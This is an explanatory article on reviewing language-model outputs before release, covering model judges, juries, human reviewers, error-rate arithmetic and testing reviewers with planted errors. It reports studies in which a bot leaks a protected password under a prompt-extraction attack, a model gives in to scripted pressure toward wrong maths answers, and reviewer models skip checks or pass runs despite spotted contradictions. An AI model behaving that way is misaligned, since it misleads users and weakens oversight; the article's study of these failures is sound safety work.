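# Reviewing AI outputs before users see them: model juries, human reviewers and how many errors they catch

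## What it means to review a model's output before release

Pre-release review is a check on a language model's output before the user receives it. Direct output goes to the user without a separate check. The output may be an answer, a label on a document, a summary or a long report, and the reviewer may be a person, another model, or several of either.

People checked work before releasing it long before language models existed. Editors read copy before it goes to print. In scientific peer review, which historians often trace to the seventeenth-century philosopher Henry Oldenburg, researchers judge one another's papers before a journal accepts them. In some branches of medicine, a second radiologist reads the same scan as the first. Around 2023, researchers began using strong language models to grade weaker models' answers on benchmarks, mostly because human graders are slow and expensive.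 Companies have since added model review to their products. Microsoft, for example, uses Anthropic's Claude to review research reports that OpenAI's GPT drafts.

### From the model to the user

Many patients cannot understand their referral letters and discharge summaries. In *Layperson-Friendly AI Translation of Medical Documents to Improve Doctor–Patient Communication*, Hasani, Richter and colleagues (2025) planned two trials of plain-language versions at a neurosurgery department in Dresden. A system built on Claude 3.5 turns the medical letter into a one- to two-page summary in simple German. A physician or a medically trained researcher then compares the summary with the letter, using a 12-item checklist. It covers whether the diagnoses and procedures are right, whether the follow-up instructions are complete, whether the warnings about risk and urgency are still there, and whether the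 model invented anything. The reviewer corrects any errors and logs the corrections. A second person also checks a tenth of the summaries so that the team can measure how often two reviewers agree. The patient gets the summary only after review, at the clinic's front desk or on the morning of discharge.

This arrangement, in which a person must approve, correct or reject an output before it takes effect, is called a human in the loop. The person is there to catch errors that the user would have no reason to suspect. For example, if the model leaves out a line telling the patient to come back at once in case of fever, the summary will still read perfectly well, and only someone with the original letter can notice the omission.

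Other reviewers could take the physician's place. The cheapest is the same model, either in the conversation where it wrote the text or in a new one. A new conversation seems to work better. In *Cross-Context Review* (2026), a second review in a new session found more deliberately inserted errors than a second review in the same session, though the experiment used one model and synthetic Korean documents. The reviewer could also be a different model or a jury, which combines the separate assessments of several judges into one decision. One or more people could also review the text, but people tend to accept a machine's suggestion even when evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias.

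### How a judge works

A judge is a language model used to assess an output, usually one that another model wrote. Often it is an ordinary general-purpose model with a different prompt. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge as a function that takes samples and a context containing the instructions, the criteria and perhaps some examples, and returns a score, a label, a ranking or a written reason.

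The reviewing model's prompt has to include the output under review, the criteria, and the form of the verdict. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) is typical. It describes the model as an expert evaluator, provides the user's question and the response, and calls for a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity, with the reasoning before the number. Whoever builds the review must still choose the minimum rating for release, and a higher minimum will block more good answers as well as more bad ones.

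A model judges outputs poorly when its criteria are vague. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) contrasts a prompt that only asks which of two responses is better with one that names accuracy, completeness, clarity and conciseness, asks for a score and a short justification on each, and fixes the format of the reply. Both prompts compare two responses, as much benchmark work does, but before release there is usually just one output, and the judge has to decide whether it is good enough by itself. *JudgeStealer* (2026) notes that the verdict may depend on the wording of the prompt and on randomness in how the model generates text, so even with a careful prompt, the same answer can pass on one run and fail on the next.

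A reviewer's verdict is more useful if it identifies the fault. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether judges could catch answers that cite an internet standard after a newer one has replaced it. Besides passing or failing an answer, their judges have to say which cited document is at fault and why, choosing from a few fixed reasons such as "replaced", "not yet published", "content error" or "unsupported". A fault counts as caught only if the judge gives the right reason. A judge that labels a replaced standard a "content error" has flagged a faulty answer but misidentified the fault, so whoever handles the flag would start looking in the wrong place.

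### Two ways to be wrong

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong outputs it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs it flags. Neither rate is much use without the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge that calls every response correct. It raises no false alarms but catches no errors, and anyone who relied on its verdicts would conclude that the system under review is right 100% of the time, regardless of its actual accuracy. A judge that flags everything catches every wrong output but also rejects every correct one.

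Real judges can come close to the second kind. Shah and colleagues paired each faulty answer with an identical answer to a question about an earlier date, before the replacement existed, so that the old citation was correct. In their pilot, one open model with 32 billion parameters flagged almost every old citation, whatever the date. It would have looked excellent if tested on the faulty answers alone. Only the correct answers showed that it was reacting to the citations' age.

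(A warning for anyone who goes to the literature: many papers use the medical terms sensitivity and specificity, and they do not agree on which is which. Lee and colleagues treat a correct answer as the "positive" case, so the catch rate is their specificity. Where the thing to be detected is the positive case, as in a medical test for a disease, the catch rate is the sensitivity.)

### What the reviewer can see

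Both rates depend heavily on what the reviewer can compare the output with. In reference-free review, the reviewer has no source, test or correct answer. In grounded review, the reviewer judges the output against a supplied source, test result or record, as the physician in Dresden does with the letter.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes an error that a judge caught only when it could see the source passages. A user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that the cost could not be determined from them. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs, which is understandable because the answer was polite and careful and did not guess. With the three passages in its prompt, the same judge flagged the answer, because one of them gave a price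 of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Even a very capable reviewer cannot tell from the answer alone whether the passages mentioned cost, because the answer would read the same either way. Kumar and colleagues also ran three judges, whose prices differ by a factor of 10 to 17, on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the catch rate and the share of correct items left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. The three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Showing the cheapest judge the document improved accuracy far more than switching to the most expensive judge.

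Reference-free review can still catch errors that are visible in the output, such as a total that does not add up or two paragraphs that contradict each other. The same team sorted 49 categories of error by where the evidence for them lies. Having the source helped most with errors that reviewers could not detect from the output alone, and on average did not help when the output contained all the evidence needed. But someone setting up a review rarely knows in advance which sort of error the model will make.

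So reviewers differ in the information they have as well as in their skill. A physician may know the patient, and an employee can look something up or call a colleague. A model judge has its prompt, whatever it retained from training, and any tools the builder gave it. Adding more judges with the same prompt does not supply the missing passage, so a jury of five could easily approve the second-floor answer unanimously.

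### What the rates add up to

What a review achieves also depends on the base error rate, which is the share of outputs that are wrong before any review. In an invented but plausible example, a reviewer with a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10% checks 1,000 outputs with a base error rate of 5%. The reviewer flags 35 of the 50 wrong outputs. The other 15 are escaped errors, which are wrong outputs that pass review and reach the user. The reviewer also flags 95 of the 950 correct outputs. The yield, the share of all outputs that pass review, is therefore 870 out of 1,000.

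The right-hand column of the table shows the same reviewer checking outputs from a model with a base error rate of 0.5%, a tenth of the earlier rate. The number of outputs is 10,000 so that the number of wrong ones stays at 50.

| | 1,000 outputs, 5% wrong | 10,000 outputs, 0.5% wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong and flagged | 35 | 35 |
| Wrong and released (escaped errors) | 15 | 15 |
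| Correct outputs | 950 | 9,950 |
| Correct but flagged (false alarms) | 95 | 995 |
| All flagged outputs | 130 | 1,030 |
| All released outputs | 870 | 8,970 |
| Yield | 87% | 89.7% |
| Share of flags that are right | 27% | 3.4% |
| Error rate among released outputs | 1.7% | 0.17% |

In the left-hand column, the review cuts the error rate users see from 5% to 1.7%, but it also holds back 95 good answers. If a person repairs all the flagged outputs and sends them on, users get all 1,000 outputs, 15 of them with errors (1.5%). In the right-hand column, the review still cuts the error rate to about a third of its original level, but someone who checks the flags now finds about 28 false alarms for each real error, compared with fewer than three in the left-hand column.

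The share of flags that are right follows from the three rates. With $b$ for the base error rate, $c$ for the catch rate and $f$ for the false-alarm rate, it is

$$\frac{b\,c}{b\,c + (1-b)\,f}$$

which is the formula that *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses for systems that watch AI agents for harmful behaviour. The flags of the reviewer in the table are mostly right only when more than 12.5% of outputs are wrong. Below that, false alarms are the majority, and they take over as the model improves. The table is probably kind to the reviewer, too, because it holds the catch rate at 70%, and the mistakes that a better model still makes may well be the ones that are harder to spot.

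*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tested whether language models could tell real bibliography entries from false ones. Without search tools, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each caught 91% of the false entries, but Claude wrongly flagged 15% of the real entries and DeepSeek 70%. About 87% of Claude's flags were right, a share raised by the fact that more than half of the test entries were false. If only 2 entries in 100 were false, then at the same detection and false-alarm rates about one in nine of Claude's flags would be right, and about one in 39 of DeepSeek's. Kim and colleagues conclude that the false-alarm rate is what limits the use of such checkers, since a person has to look into every flag.

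To keep 27% of the flags right in the right-hand column, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to just under 1%. Breast screening has achieved such a rate. In *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, a single radiologist referred 1.24% of examinations for further tests and found 4.64 cancers per 1,000 examinations, or 63.9% of all the cancers. That implies a base rate of about 0.7% and a false-alarm rate of about 0.8%, and more than a third of the referrals were right. The trade-off was that the radiologists missed over a third of the cancers. Adding a second reader led to 148 more referrals, which found 37 more cancers and raised the share found to 68.6%.

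Adding a second reader can also increase false alarms. *Added value of double reading in diagnostic radiology, a systematic review* includes Quekel's 2001 study of chest X-rays, in which an independent second reader raised the detection rate for lung cancer from 33% to 46% and the false-alarm rate from 8% to 13%. In screening, where few people have the disease, this would produce far more extra false alarms than extra cancers detected.

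## Choosing where the review sits and what it may do

Once a reviewer has flagged an output, the system can block it, rewrite it, escalate it to a stronger model or a person, or give it to the user with a note of where the reviewers disagree. Two systems with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate can serve users very differently, depending on which action the builder picks.

### Before launch, at each step or at the end

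A review can also come much earlier than delivery. The scientific publisher Elsevier uses a jury of two models to assess its AI search tools, including the chemistry database Reaxys and the medical database Embase. According to Roche (2025) in *LLMs as a Jury*, the checks separately cover how the system interpreted the question, what information it retrieved, and the answer it wrote, which helps to locate a fault. For example, a chemist who asks about "lead compounds" may mean promising drug candidates or compounds of the metal. If the system picks the wrong meaning, everything that follows can be accurate and well sourced but useless to the chemist.

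Elsevier has used the jury largely to evaluate products, including Embase AI before its launch. The company can use this kind of review to judge whether a tool is ready without making users wait longer for answers. But the review can't stop a particular wrong answer from reaching a user. That requires checking each output as it is generated, before the user sees it.

Later checks also depend on what the first step produces. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test*, a 2026 benchmark of six layers of checking, found that the initial data extraction limited how many usable records the pipeline could produce. This is presumably because a later check can reject a bad record but cannot recover one that the first step missed. InfoQ advises fixing extraction before adding checks.

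### Blocking the output

The simplest reviewer either lets an output through or stops it. If it stops the output, the user gets an apology or nothing. The delay is the time one review takes. The reviewer in the earlier table leaves 130 out of 1,000 users without an answer, and 95 of them would have received a correct one. Losing that many correct answers may be worthwhile for questions about drug doses but not for restaurant tips.

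Blocking doubtful outputs can raise the accuracy of what users see while leaving them with fewer correct answers. Suppose a model extracts 100 records and gets 80 right. A check withholds 25 of them, 15 wrong and 10 right. Accuracy among the released records rises from 80% to 93%, but the user now has 70 correct records instead of 80. In InfoQ's benchmark, voting and self-correction, in which a model revises its own work, followed this pattern. They withheld doubtful records but did not restore accuracy, although builders often expect them to do more. Replacing generation with deterministic lookups improved reliability more. In a lookup, ordinary software fetches a value from a table, so the model cannot make one up.

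A system can recover some of the answers lost to rejection by asking for a new draft whenever the reviewer rejects one. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) measured the drawbacks of doing this. They had GPT-4o-mini solve a maths problem, then sent it a scripted message insisting on a plausible wrong answer. In 62 of 100 trials, the model ended with an incorrect answer. Six copies of the same model then checked each final answer, and if too few approved, the generator started again.

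The system needed 2,405 drafts to get 1,000 approved answers. Of those, 156 were wrong, so the error rate fell from 62% to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of answering without checks. (The paper gives the threshold as four approvals out of six, but its formulas reproduce its predicted error rates only with a threshold of three.)

The arithmetic carries over to any review that blocks and redraws. With $b$, $c$ and $f$ again standing for the base error rate, catch rate and false-alarm rate, the yield of a single round is

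$$Y = b(1-c) + (1-b)(1-f)$$

The error rate among released outputs is $b(1-c)/Y$, and each released output takes $1/Y$ drafts on average. If a round includes $n$ checks, each costing $q$ times as much as a draft, a released output costs as much as $(1+nq)/Y$ drafts on average. In the maths experiment, a check cost 29% as much as a draft, so a round with six checks cost about as much as 2.8 drafts. The system needed 2.4 rounds on average.

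The average delay is a bit misleading because, at that acceptance rate, about one answer in 15 takes six drafts or more, and a user waiting for one of those will notice. Running the six checks at the same time makes each round shorter but costs more than running them one after another, when the system can stop as soon as the remaining votes can't change the result.

In a second experiment, Watts and Sokol gave a customer service bot a password and told it not to reveal it, then attacked it with a prompt that had extracted the password in 11 of 50 earlier attempts (22%). With six checkers, the bot needed 1,137 drafts to produce 1,000 approved replies, and 32 of the approved replies (3.2%) leaked the password. The checkers wrongly rejected only one draft, so the other 136 rejected drafts were also leaks. In total, 168 of the 1,137 drafts leaked the password, or about 15%, and the checkers caught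 about four in five of them. Comparing the 3.2% with the earlier 22% instead of this 15% would overstate the improvement.

Both tests favoured redrawing, because the generator sometimes gave a good answer. If a model gets a question wrong every time, another draft won't help, and the loop will continue until the checkers approve a wrong answer by mistake. A builder therefore needs to limit the number of attempts and plan for what happens after the last one.

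There is a similar problem with errors that checkers like. Watts and Sokol prove that adding checkers can push the error rate as low as one wants, provided that some good answer wins approval more often than every bad one. If the checkers' favourite is a wrong answer, a stricter vote will filter out its competitors. The paper's estimate of one failure in a trillion, at 109 times the original cost, extrapolates from 100 sampled answers to a single maths problem, and nobody should plan around it. (How votes combine is the subject of a later section.)

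### Rewriting the output

A reviewer with the power to rewrite the draft changes what it considers wrong and sends on the new version. Every user gets an answer, so the yield is 100%. The user waits for both the review and the rewriting, and rewriting a long report may take about as long as writing the draft did.

The danger is that the reviewer "corrects" something that was right. The net gain is the number of wrong outputs repaired minus the number of correct outputs spoiled. If a reviewer successfully repairs a share $r$ of the wrong outputs it flags and spoils a share $s$ of the correct outputs it flags, the net gain per output is

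$$b\,c\,r - (1-b)\,f\,s$$

The table continues the example from the previous section. We assume, for illustration, that the reviewer repairs 60% of the wrong outputs it flags and spoils 5% of the correct ones.

| | 1,000 outputs, 5% wrong | 10,000 outputs, 0.5% wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| Wrong outputs before review | 50 | 50 |
| Wrong outputs flagged | 35 | 35 |
| Correct outputs flagged | 95 | 995 |
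| Wrong outputs repaired | 21 | 21 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 5 | 50 |
| Net gain | +16 | −29 |
| Wrong outputs delivered | 34 | 79 |

Rewriting removes about a third of the errors with the weaker model, but the same reviewer adds more errors than it removes with the better model. To break even there, it could spoil at most about 2% of the correct outputs it flags.

Some reviewers rewrite every output without first flagging likely errors, which puts every correct output at risk. When 5% of outputs are wrong, there are 19 correct outputs for each wrong one, so rewriting reduces the number of wrong outputs only if the share of correct outputs it spoils is less than a nineteenth of the share of wrong outputs it repairs. For long reports, it makes more sense to count claims than documents, since a rewrite can easily fix one figure and damage another on the same page.

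One remedy is to limit what the model can change. On a developer blog, Microsoft (2026) describes a system that builds documents from log entries. The model only answers set questions about each entry, such as which section it belongs in. Ordinary code then rebuilds every record from the original source and adds only the fields the model had to supply. The model can still put an entry in the wrong section, but it can't garble the rest of the entry. A builder could restrict a reviewer the same way, for example by letting it propose a new date for a record while the code leaves every other field unchanged.

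### A deployed rewriter: Microsoft's Critique

Researcher, an agent in Microsoft's Copilot, searches the web and a company's own files and writes a report. On March 30, 2026, Microsoft added a review step called Critique. OpenAI's GPT writes the report, and Anthropic's Claude reviews it before delivery. Microsoft's announcement, *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (gauravanand, 2026), describes a reviewer that checks whether the sources are reputable, whether the report covers the whole request, and whether each key claim has a precise citation, then produces an improved report. Microsoft says the reviewer should do this without becoming a second author, but the line between editing and authorship is hard to draw when the reviewer can rewrite the whole text.

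Microsoft tested Critique on *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark that researchers from academia and Perplexity, an AI search company, had published a month earlier. It contains 100 complex research tasks from 10 domains, based on requests from Perplexity's users. Each task has about 39 criteria, which experts drafted with a model's help. A judge decides whether the report meets each criterion, and some criteria count more than others toward the final score.

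Researcher with Critique scored 7.0 points higher than Perplexity Deep Research running on Claude Opus 4.6, the best system in the original paper. Microsoft also reports this lead as 13.88% of Perplexity's score, which implies scores of roughly 57 and 50. In the main results of *DRACO*, however, Perplexity's system scored 70.5. The judge for those results was Gemini 3 Pro, while Microsoft used GPT-5.2, the strictest of the paper's three judges. *DRACO* found that systems ranked in the same order whichever model judged them, so the lead may well be real, but the scores depend heavily on the judge.

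Microsoft also ran Researcher without Critique, using the same judge. This shows what the review contributed, which the comparison with Perplexity can't, because those two products differ in much more than Critique. Adding Critique raised the score for breadth and depth of analysis by 3.33, for presentation by 3.04 and for factual accuracy by 2.58. Citation quality improved too. The overall gain was statistically significant in 8 of the 10 domains, all except academic questions and "needle in a haystack" tasks, which have a narrower scope.

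So part of the gain does come from the added review step. It is less clear that using a different model as the reviewer contributed. Critique gives the report a second round of work, and a second round by GPT might have achieved some of the same gain. Microsoft doesn't report testing this.

The gain in factual accuracy may come from Critique adding facts the draft left out, although Microsoft interprets it as a sign that Critique challenges weak claims. On average, a task in the benchmark has 20.5 criteria for factual accuracy, of which 20.1 reward the report for stating an expected fact correctly and only 0.4 penalise a false or harmful statement. A false claim about anything else will usually not lower the score. The largest gain was in breadth and depth, which fits this explanation. The result is therefore little evidence of how many false claims Critique removes or introduces. The accounting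 above would need a claim-by-claim comparison of drafts and final reports.

InfoQ's finding that self-correction did not restore accuracy doesn't necessarily conflict with this. A reviewer can nearly always improve a report by adding a useful fact or making a paragraph clearer, but a database field has a right value, and a reviewer who doesn't know it can only guess or leave the field empty.

### Escalating the doubtful cases

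With escalation, the first reviewer settles the cases it can and passes the rest to a more reliable reviewer. Most users wait only a little longer than they would for direct output, but a few wait much longer, especially if a person has to review the case. The yield can stay near 100% as long as that person keeps up. At five minutes per flag, the 130 flags in the earlier example would take about 11 hours to review for every 1,000 outputs.

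In Elsevier's jury, two models rate each response from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance and other factors, and must justify their ratings. A person makes the final decision when the models disagree or the question is complex. Otherwise the rating stands, though people spot-check some of the cases in which the models agreed. GPT-4 and Gemma 2, an open model from Google, did relatively well as judges in the team's tests, and the team has kept trying newer models since.

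In early 2024, comparing four models took 45 experts four weeks. According to Roche, using the jury has cut the experts' workload in search evaluations by more than 80%. That figure measures effort, and a jury whose models always agreed would cut the workload even more, whether or not they were right. Reliability depends on how often both models accept the same bad answer. Only the spot checks can show that, and Roche doesn't give their results. By July 2025 Elsevier had extended the jury from Reaxys to Embase and PharmaPendium, its drug database, with new prompts and new validation for each.

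The form of the question also affects reviewers' workload. *Quickly creating NER data with Vibe NLP* (Honnibal, 2026) describes a workflow for named entity recognition, which means marking names of people, companies and the like in a text. Several small models label the text, and an algorithm combines their labels. People then answer yes-or-no questions about the results. The algorithm runs again with their answers, and only the cases that are still uncertain go to a full manual review. Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer, but they work only when the system can narrow the doubt to one label. They would be of little use for a discharge summary that might have left something out.

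Escalation fails unnoticed when the first reviewer is confident but wrong, because the case never reaches the person who would have caught the error. Escalating too many cases is also a problem, because it leaves that person less time for each one. Later sections cover which cases to escalate and how well people handle them.

### Showing the user where reviewers disagree

When Claude and GPT differ over a figure under Critique, the disagreement is settled before the user receives the report. Microsoft's other new feature, Council, leaves the decision to the user. GPT and Claude research the same question at the same time and each write a complete report. A judge model then summarizes where the reports agree, where they diverge and what each adds that the other doesn't. Microsoft's *Auto Critique and Model Council features in Researcher (Frontier program)* (2026) calls this summary a "cover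 letter". The user can then choose one report or combine the two.

Council doesn't withhold anything, so the yield is 100%. Because the two models work in parallel, the user waits for the slower one and then for the cover letter that summarizes their reports. The system does the research twice, and the user may have two long reports to read. Someone who reads only the cover letter saves reading time but relies on a summary that no one has reviewed.

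The display is most useful when the user can settle the disagreement. An analyst who sees two different revenue figures for the same company can check its annual report. A patient who sees two different drug doses has a much harder time checking, and may pick the one that sounds more confident. Agreement between the reports can also mislead users. If both models relied on the same outdated article, the cover letter would list their shared mistake as a point of agreement, and the user would have less reason to check it than with a single report. Microsoft says that Council lets users choose "with higher confidence", but the announcement gives test results only for Critique, so it is unclear whether that confidence is justified.

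According to the current version of Microsoft's *Use model choice in the Researcher agent*, Council is still in preview, and only customers in Frontier, the company's early-access programme, can use it or the new features of the automatic setting. Critique runs by default under that setting if the organisation's administrator has enabled Anthropic's models. As of April 2026, administrators had no separate switch for Council or Critique, and turning on Claude for writing reports turned on both.

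## Testing a reviewer with known errors

The worked examples so far assumed a catch rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. With a real reviewer, the builder has to measure both rates, using outputs whose errors are already known. A single number, such as overall accuracy or agreement with human raters, is easier to report, but it can be high even when the reviewer misses most errors.

### Why high agreement can mean little

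Choosing a reviewer by how often it agrees with people can favor one that catches no errors. Suppose people check 1,000 outputs and find 950 right and 50 wrong. A reviewer that approves everything agrees with them 95% of the time. The reviewer in the earlier table catches 35 of the 50 errors but also flags 95 correct outputs, so it agrees with them only 89% of the time.

A common correction is Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

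$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if each side kept its number of flags but chose the outputs at random. The table adds a third reviewer, which flags very few outputs.

| Reviewer | Errors caught (of 50) | False alarms (of 950) | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 95.0% | 0 |
| Flags very little | 20 | 19 | 95.1% | 0.42 |
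| Earlier example | 35 | 95 | 89.0% | 0.34 |

A reviewer that approves everything scores zero on kappa, but a reviewer that misses 60% of the errors can still score higher than one that misses 30%, if the second raises many more false alarms. This is because kappa treats a missed error and a false alarm as equally bad. When the outputs are drug doses, a missed error is usually worse.

Reviewers with similar accuracy can miss very different shares of errors. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) gave 12 models 114 pairs of hardware-design modules, with one correct and one buggy module in each pair. GPT-4.1 was right about 70% of the modules and Llama 3.3 70B about 66%, but GPT-4.1 missed 2% of the bugs and Llama missed 26%. Most of the mistakes in this test were false alarms. In *SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, 60–65% of the top three judges' mistakes were wrong answers they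 accepted. So a builder can't assume whether a new reviewer will mostly raise false alarms or mostly miss errors.

A reviewer judged by its agreement with people also scores higher when it misses the same errors they do. Its agreement rate needs to be compared with that of a trivial rule. In Alharbi (2026), *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, a model acting as editor matched a conference's decisions 60.6% of the time, exactly as often as a rule that accepted every paper with a mean review score of at least 6.

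### Building the test

A usable test takes six steps:

1. List the types of error that matter for this product and how much harm each could do. For a discharge summary, the list might include a wrong dose, an invented diagnosis and a missing warning.
2. Collect natural errors, which are mistakes the model really made, from complaints, correction logs and careful audits of random outputs.
3. Plant errors of each type in copies of outputs that someone has verified, one error per copy, and keep the originals.
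4. Mix in the originals and other correct outputs, including some that look unusual.
5. Run the reviewer blind, with the prompt, sources and flagging rule it will have in operation and no hint about which outputs are faulty.
6. Report the catch rate for each type of error and the false-alarm rate on correct outputs, with the number of cases and an interval for each.

Finding natural errors to test a reviewer with is slow. A complaint log contains only the errors that users noticed, so it leaves out the ones a reviewer most needs to catch. Good models also make few mistakes. At a base error rate of 0.5%, someone would have to audit about 10,000 outputs to find 50 natural errors, which is why most tests rely on planted ones.

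In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) tested whether six models could catch known errors made by AI agents that look up results and place orders in patient records. Ghafouri took 193 runs that had passed both a benchmark's grader and a stricter set of rules, and made 416 faulty copies with eight types of error, such as the wrong patient, a tenfold error in a dose or a skipped laboratory check. The models judged the originals and the copies separately. They also judged 60 copies with harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to check whether they were reacting to the editing itself.

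The judges needed the originals to tell faulty runs from correct ones. When they saw only the agent's final answer, they flagged more than half of the faulty runs but also 56% of the correct ones.

With the full record, the judges caught 84% of the planted errors on average, ranging from 99% for swapped units down to 49% for values that the agent had misreported. The average also depends on the mix of errors in the test. If misreported values made up half of all errors in real use, the same judges would catch only about 70%. The judges' explanations are useful here too. Ghafouri looked at 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine where the judge had noted that a value contradicted the record but passed the run anyway. A clearer instruction might fix that.

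As with the bibliography checkers described earlier, a much smaller share of flags would be correct in normal use than in the test. Ghafouri calculates that 63% of the best judge's flags would be correct if 5% of runs were faulty, but only 25% if 1% were.

An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) shows why the test has to be blind. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked short financial briefs against company filings, and 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the prompt gave the true error rate, no wrong figure got through. When the prompt put the rate at 3%, the model looked up nothing for 29 of 40 briefs, and nine of the 40 went out with a wrong figure. A prompt that hints at planted errors could therefore make a reviewer look much more careful than it will be in normal use. Human reviewers may also become suspicious if half the items in their queue are wrong.

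### What planted errors can and can't show

If a reviewer misses a crude error planted as a test, there is little reason to trust it to catch subtler ones. A high catch rate is weaker evidence that a reviewer is reliable, because planted errors are often easier to spot than natural ones.

Mahmud compared natural and planted bugs on the same 42 hardware designs. The natural bugs came from models' failed attempts to write the module, and each planted bug was a single small change to correct code. The 12 reviewers together missed 28 of 504 natural bugs (5.6%) and 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). According to Mahmud, one likely reason is that a change such as a swapped operator stands out, while a model's own bug is in code that looks right throughout.

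*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models as code reviewers and found a much larger gap. It measured them by F1, a score that combines the share of flags that are right with the share of errors found. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on changes from real projects. But the real changes had a median of 117 lines, compared with 5 for the planted ones. The answer key for the real changes also treated whatever a fix had altered as the location of a bug, although fixes often include unrelated tidying. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the drop comes from natural bugs being harder to find.

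Planting an error can also leave traces in the text. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), human raters read 50 contradictions that a model had inserted into scientific papers and found that 34% did not fit the surrounding sentences. A reviewer might flag such a passage for its awkward prose without noticing the contradiction.

Planted errors also need to be neither too easy nor too hard to find. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, had to replace a first set because the models found them too easily. If an error contradicts nothing the reviewer can see, the reviewer can catch it only by luck. It helps to plant each type of error at several levels of subtlety. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) did this, and detection generally rose from subtle errors to blatant ones.

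Reviewers need to be tested separately on omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that compared clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. The main measure was how often a judge scored a faulty note below the correct version, with ties counting half, so guessing gives 0.5. The design that did best on omissions scored 0.63 on them, compared with 0.94 on added or altered content.

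Even 0.63 overstates how well the judges would do in operation, where there is no correct version of the note to compare with. Judging one note at a time, the same design flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the complete ones. These judges ran with reasoning switched off to save money and time, so stronger settings may do better. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) also found that judges detected most planted false findings but undercounted missing findings when a report had several.

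Planting an omission in a clinical note means removing every mention of a fact, and about a third of the facts that Fox and colleagues traced appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, 71 passed a check that it was gone and that the note still read naturally. A tester who skips this check will mark the reviewer wrong for not reporting an omission when the fact is still in the note.

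### When the answer key is wrong

The answer key may be wrong even when experts wrote it. For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished research problems with their own solutions. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong. The team rechecked them with the physicists and found subtle errors in the original solutions. In all these cases, the model's answers were right after the corrections, and its final score was 49 out of 50. Two other questions had left a convention open, so the team had to accept more than one answer.

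Older physics benchmarks had worse problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, asked experts to re-examine cases that six benchmarks had scored as model errors. On the three benchmarks that drew on public exercises and exams, the error was in the question, the reference solution or the grading in 148 of 152 cases, and the model was wrong in the other four.

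The answer key in a test of reviewers can also be wrong. Mahmud found that six supposedly buggy modules, out of 120, had correct logic and failed only because of quirks in the simulation. Those six accounted for half of the bugs that reviewers had apparently missed. An apparent false alarm can also be a mistake in the key. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) includes cases where the judge had found a real error other than the one under test.

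A few wrong labels in the answer key distort a reviewer's measured catch rate most when real errors are rare. Suppose a test has 950 correct outputs and 50 errors, and the key wrongly marks 2% of the correct outputs as errors. The key then lists 19 false errors along with the 50 real ones, so a reviewer who judged every output correctly would seem to catch only 50 of 69, or 72%. In a test with 500 correct outputs and 500 errors, the same rate of mislabelling would lower the measured catch rate only to 98%.

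Someone should therefore recheck every apparent miss and false alarm before counting it, ideally without knowing which verdict came from the answer key. They should also check a sample of the cases where the reviewer and the key agree. Checking only the disagreements can raise the reviewer's score but hardly lower it, because errors that the reviewer and the key share go unnoticed.

### How much a test of a given size can show

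A reviewer that catches 35 of 50 errors has a measured catch rate of 70%, but another 50 errors might give a different figure. One standard 95% interval, the Wilson interval, for a measured rate $\hat c$ from $n$ cases is

$$\frac{\hat c+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat c(1-\hat c)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

with $z=1.96$. Here it gives $(0.738\pm0.133)/1.077$, so the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. With 140 of 200, the interval narrows to 63–76%. Results for single error types are much rougher: 7 out of 10 is compatible with anything from 40% to 89%.

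For an audit that finds no errors, there is a handy shortcut. If a share $p$ of outputs is wrong, the chance that $k$ independent audits all come back clean is $(1-p)^k$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^k=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/k}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{k}\approx\frac{3}{k}$$

By the rule of three, if n checks find no errors, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 audits with no errors (299 by the exact formula), or 473 if one of them finds an error. The rule also applies to the errors a reviewer misses, so a reviewer that catches all 30 planted errors may still miss up to about 10% of similar errors.

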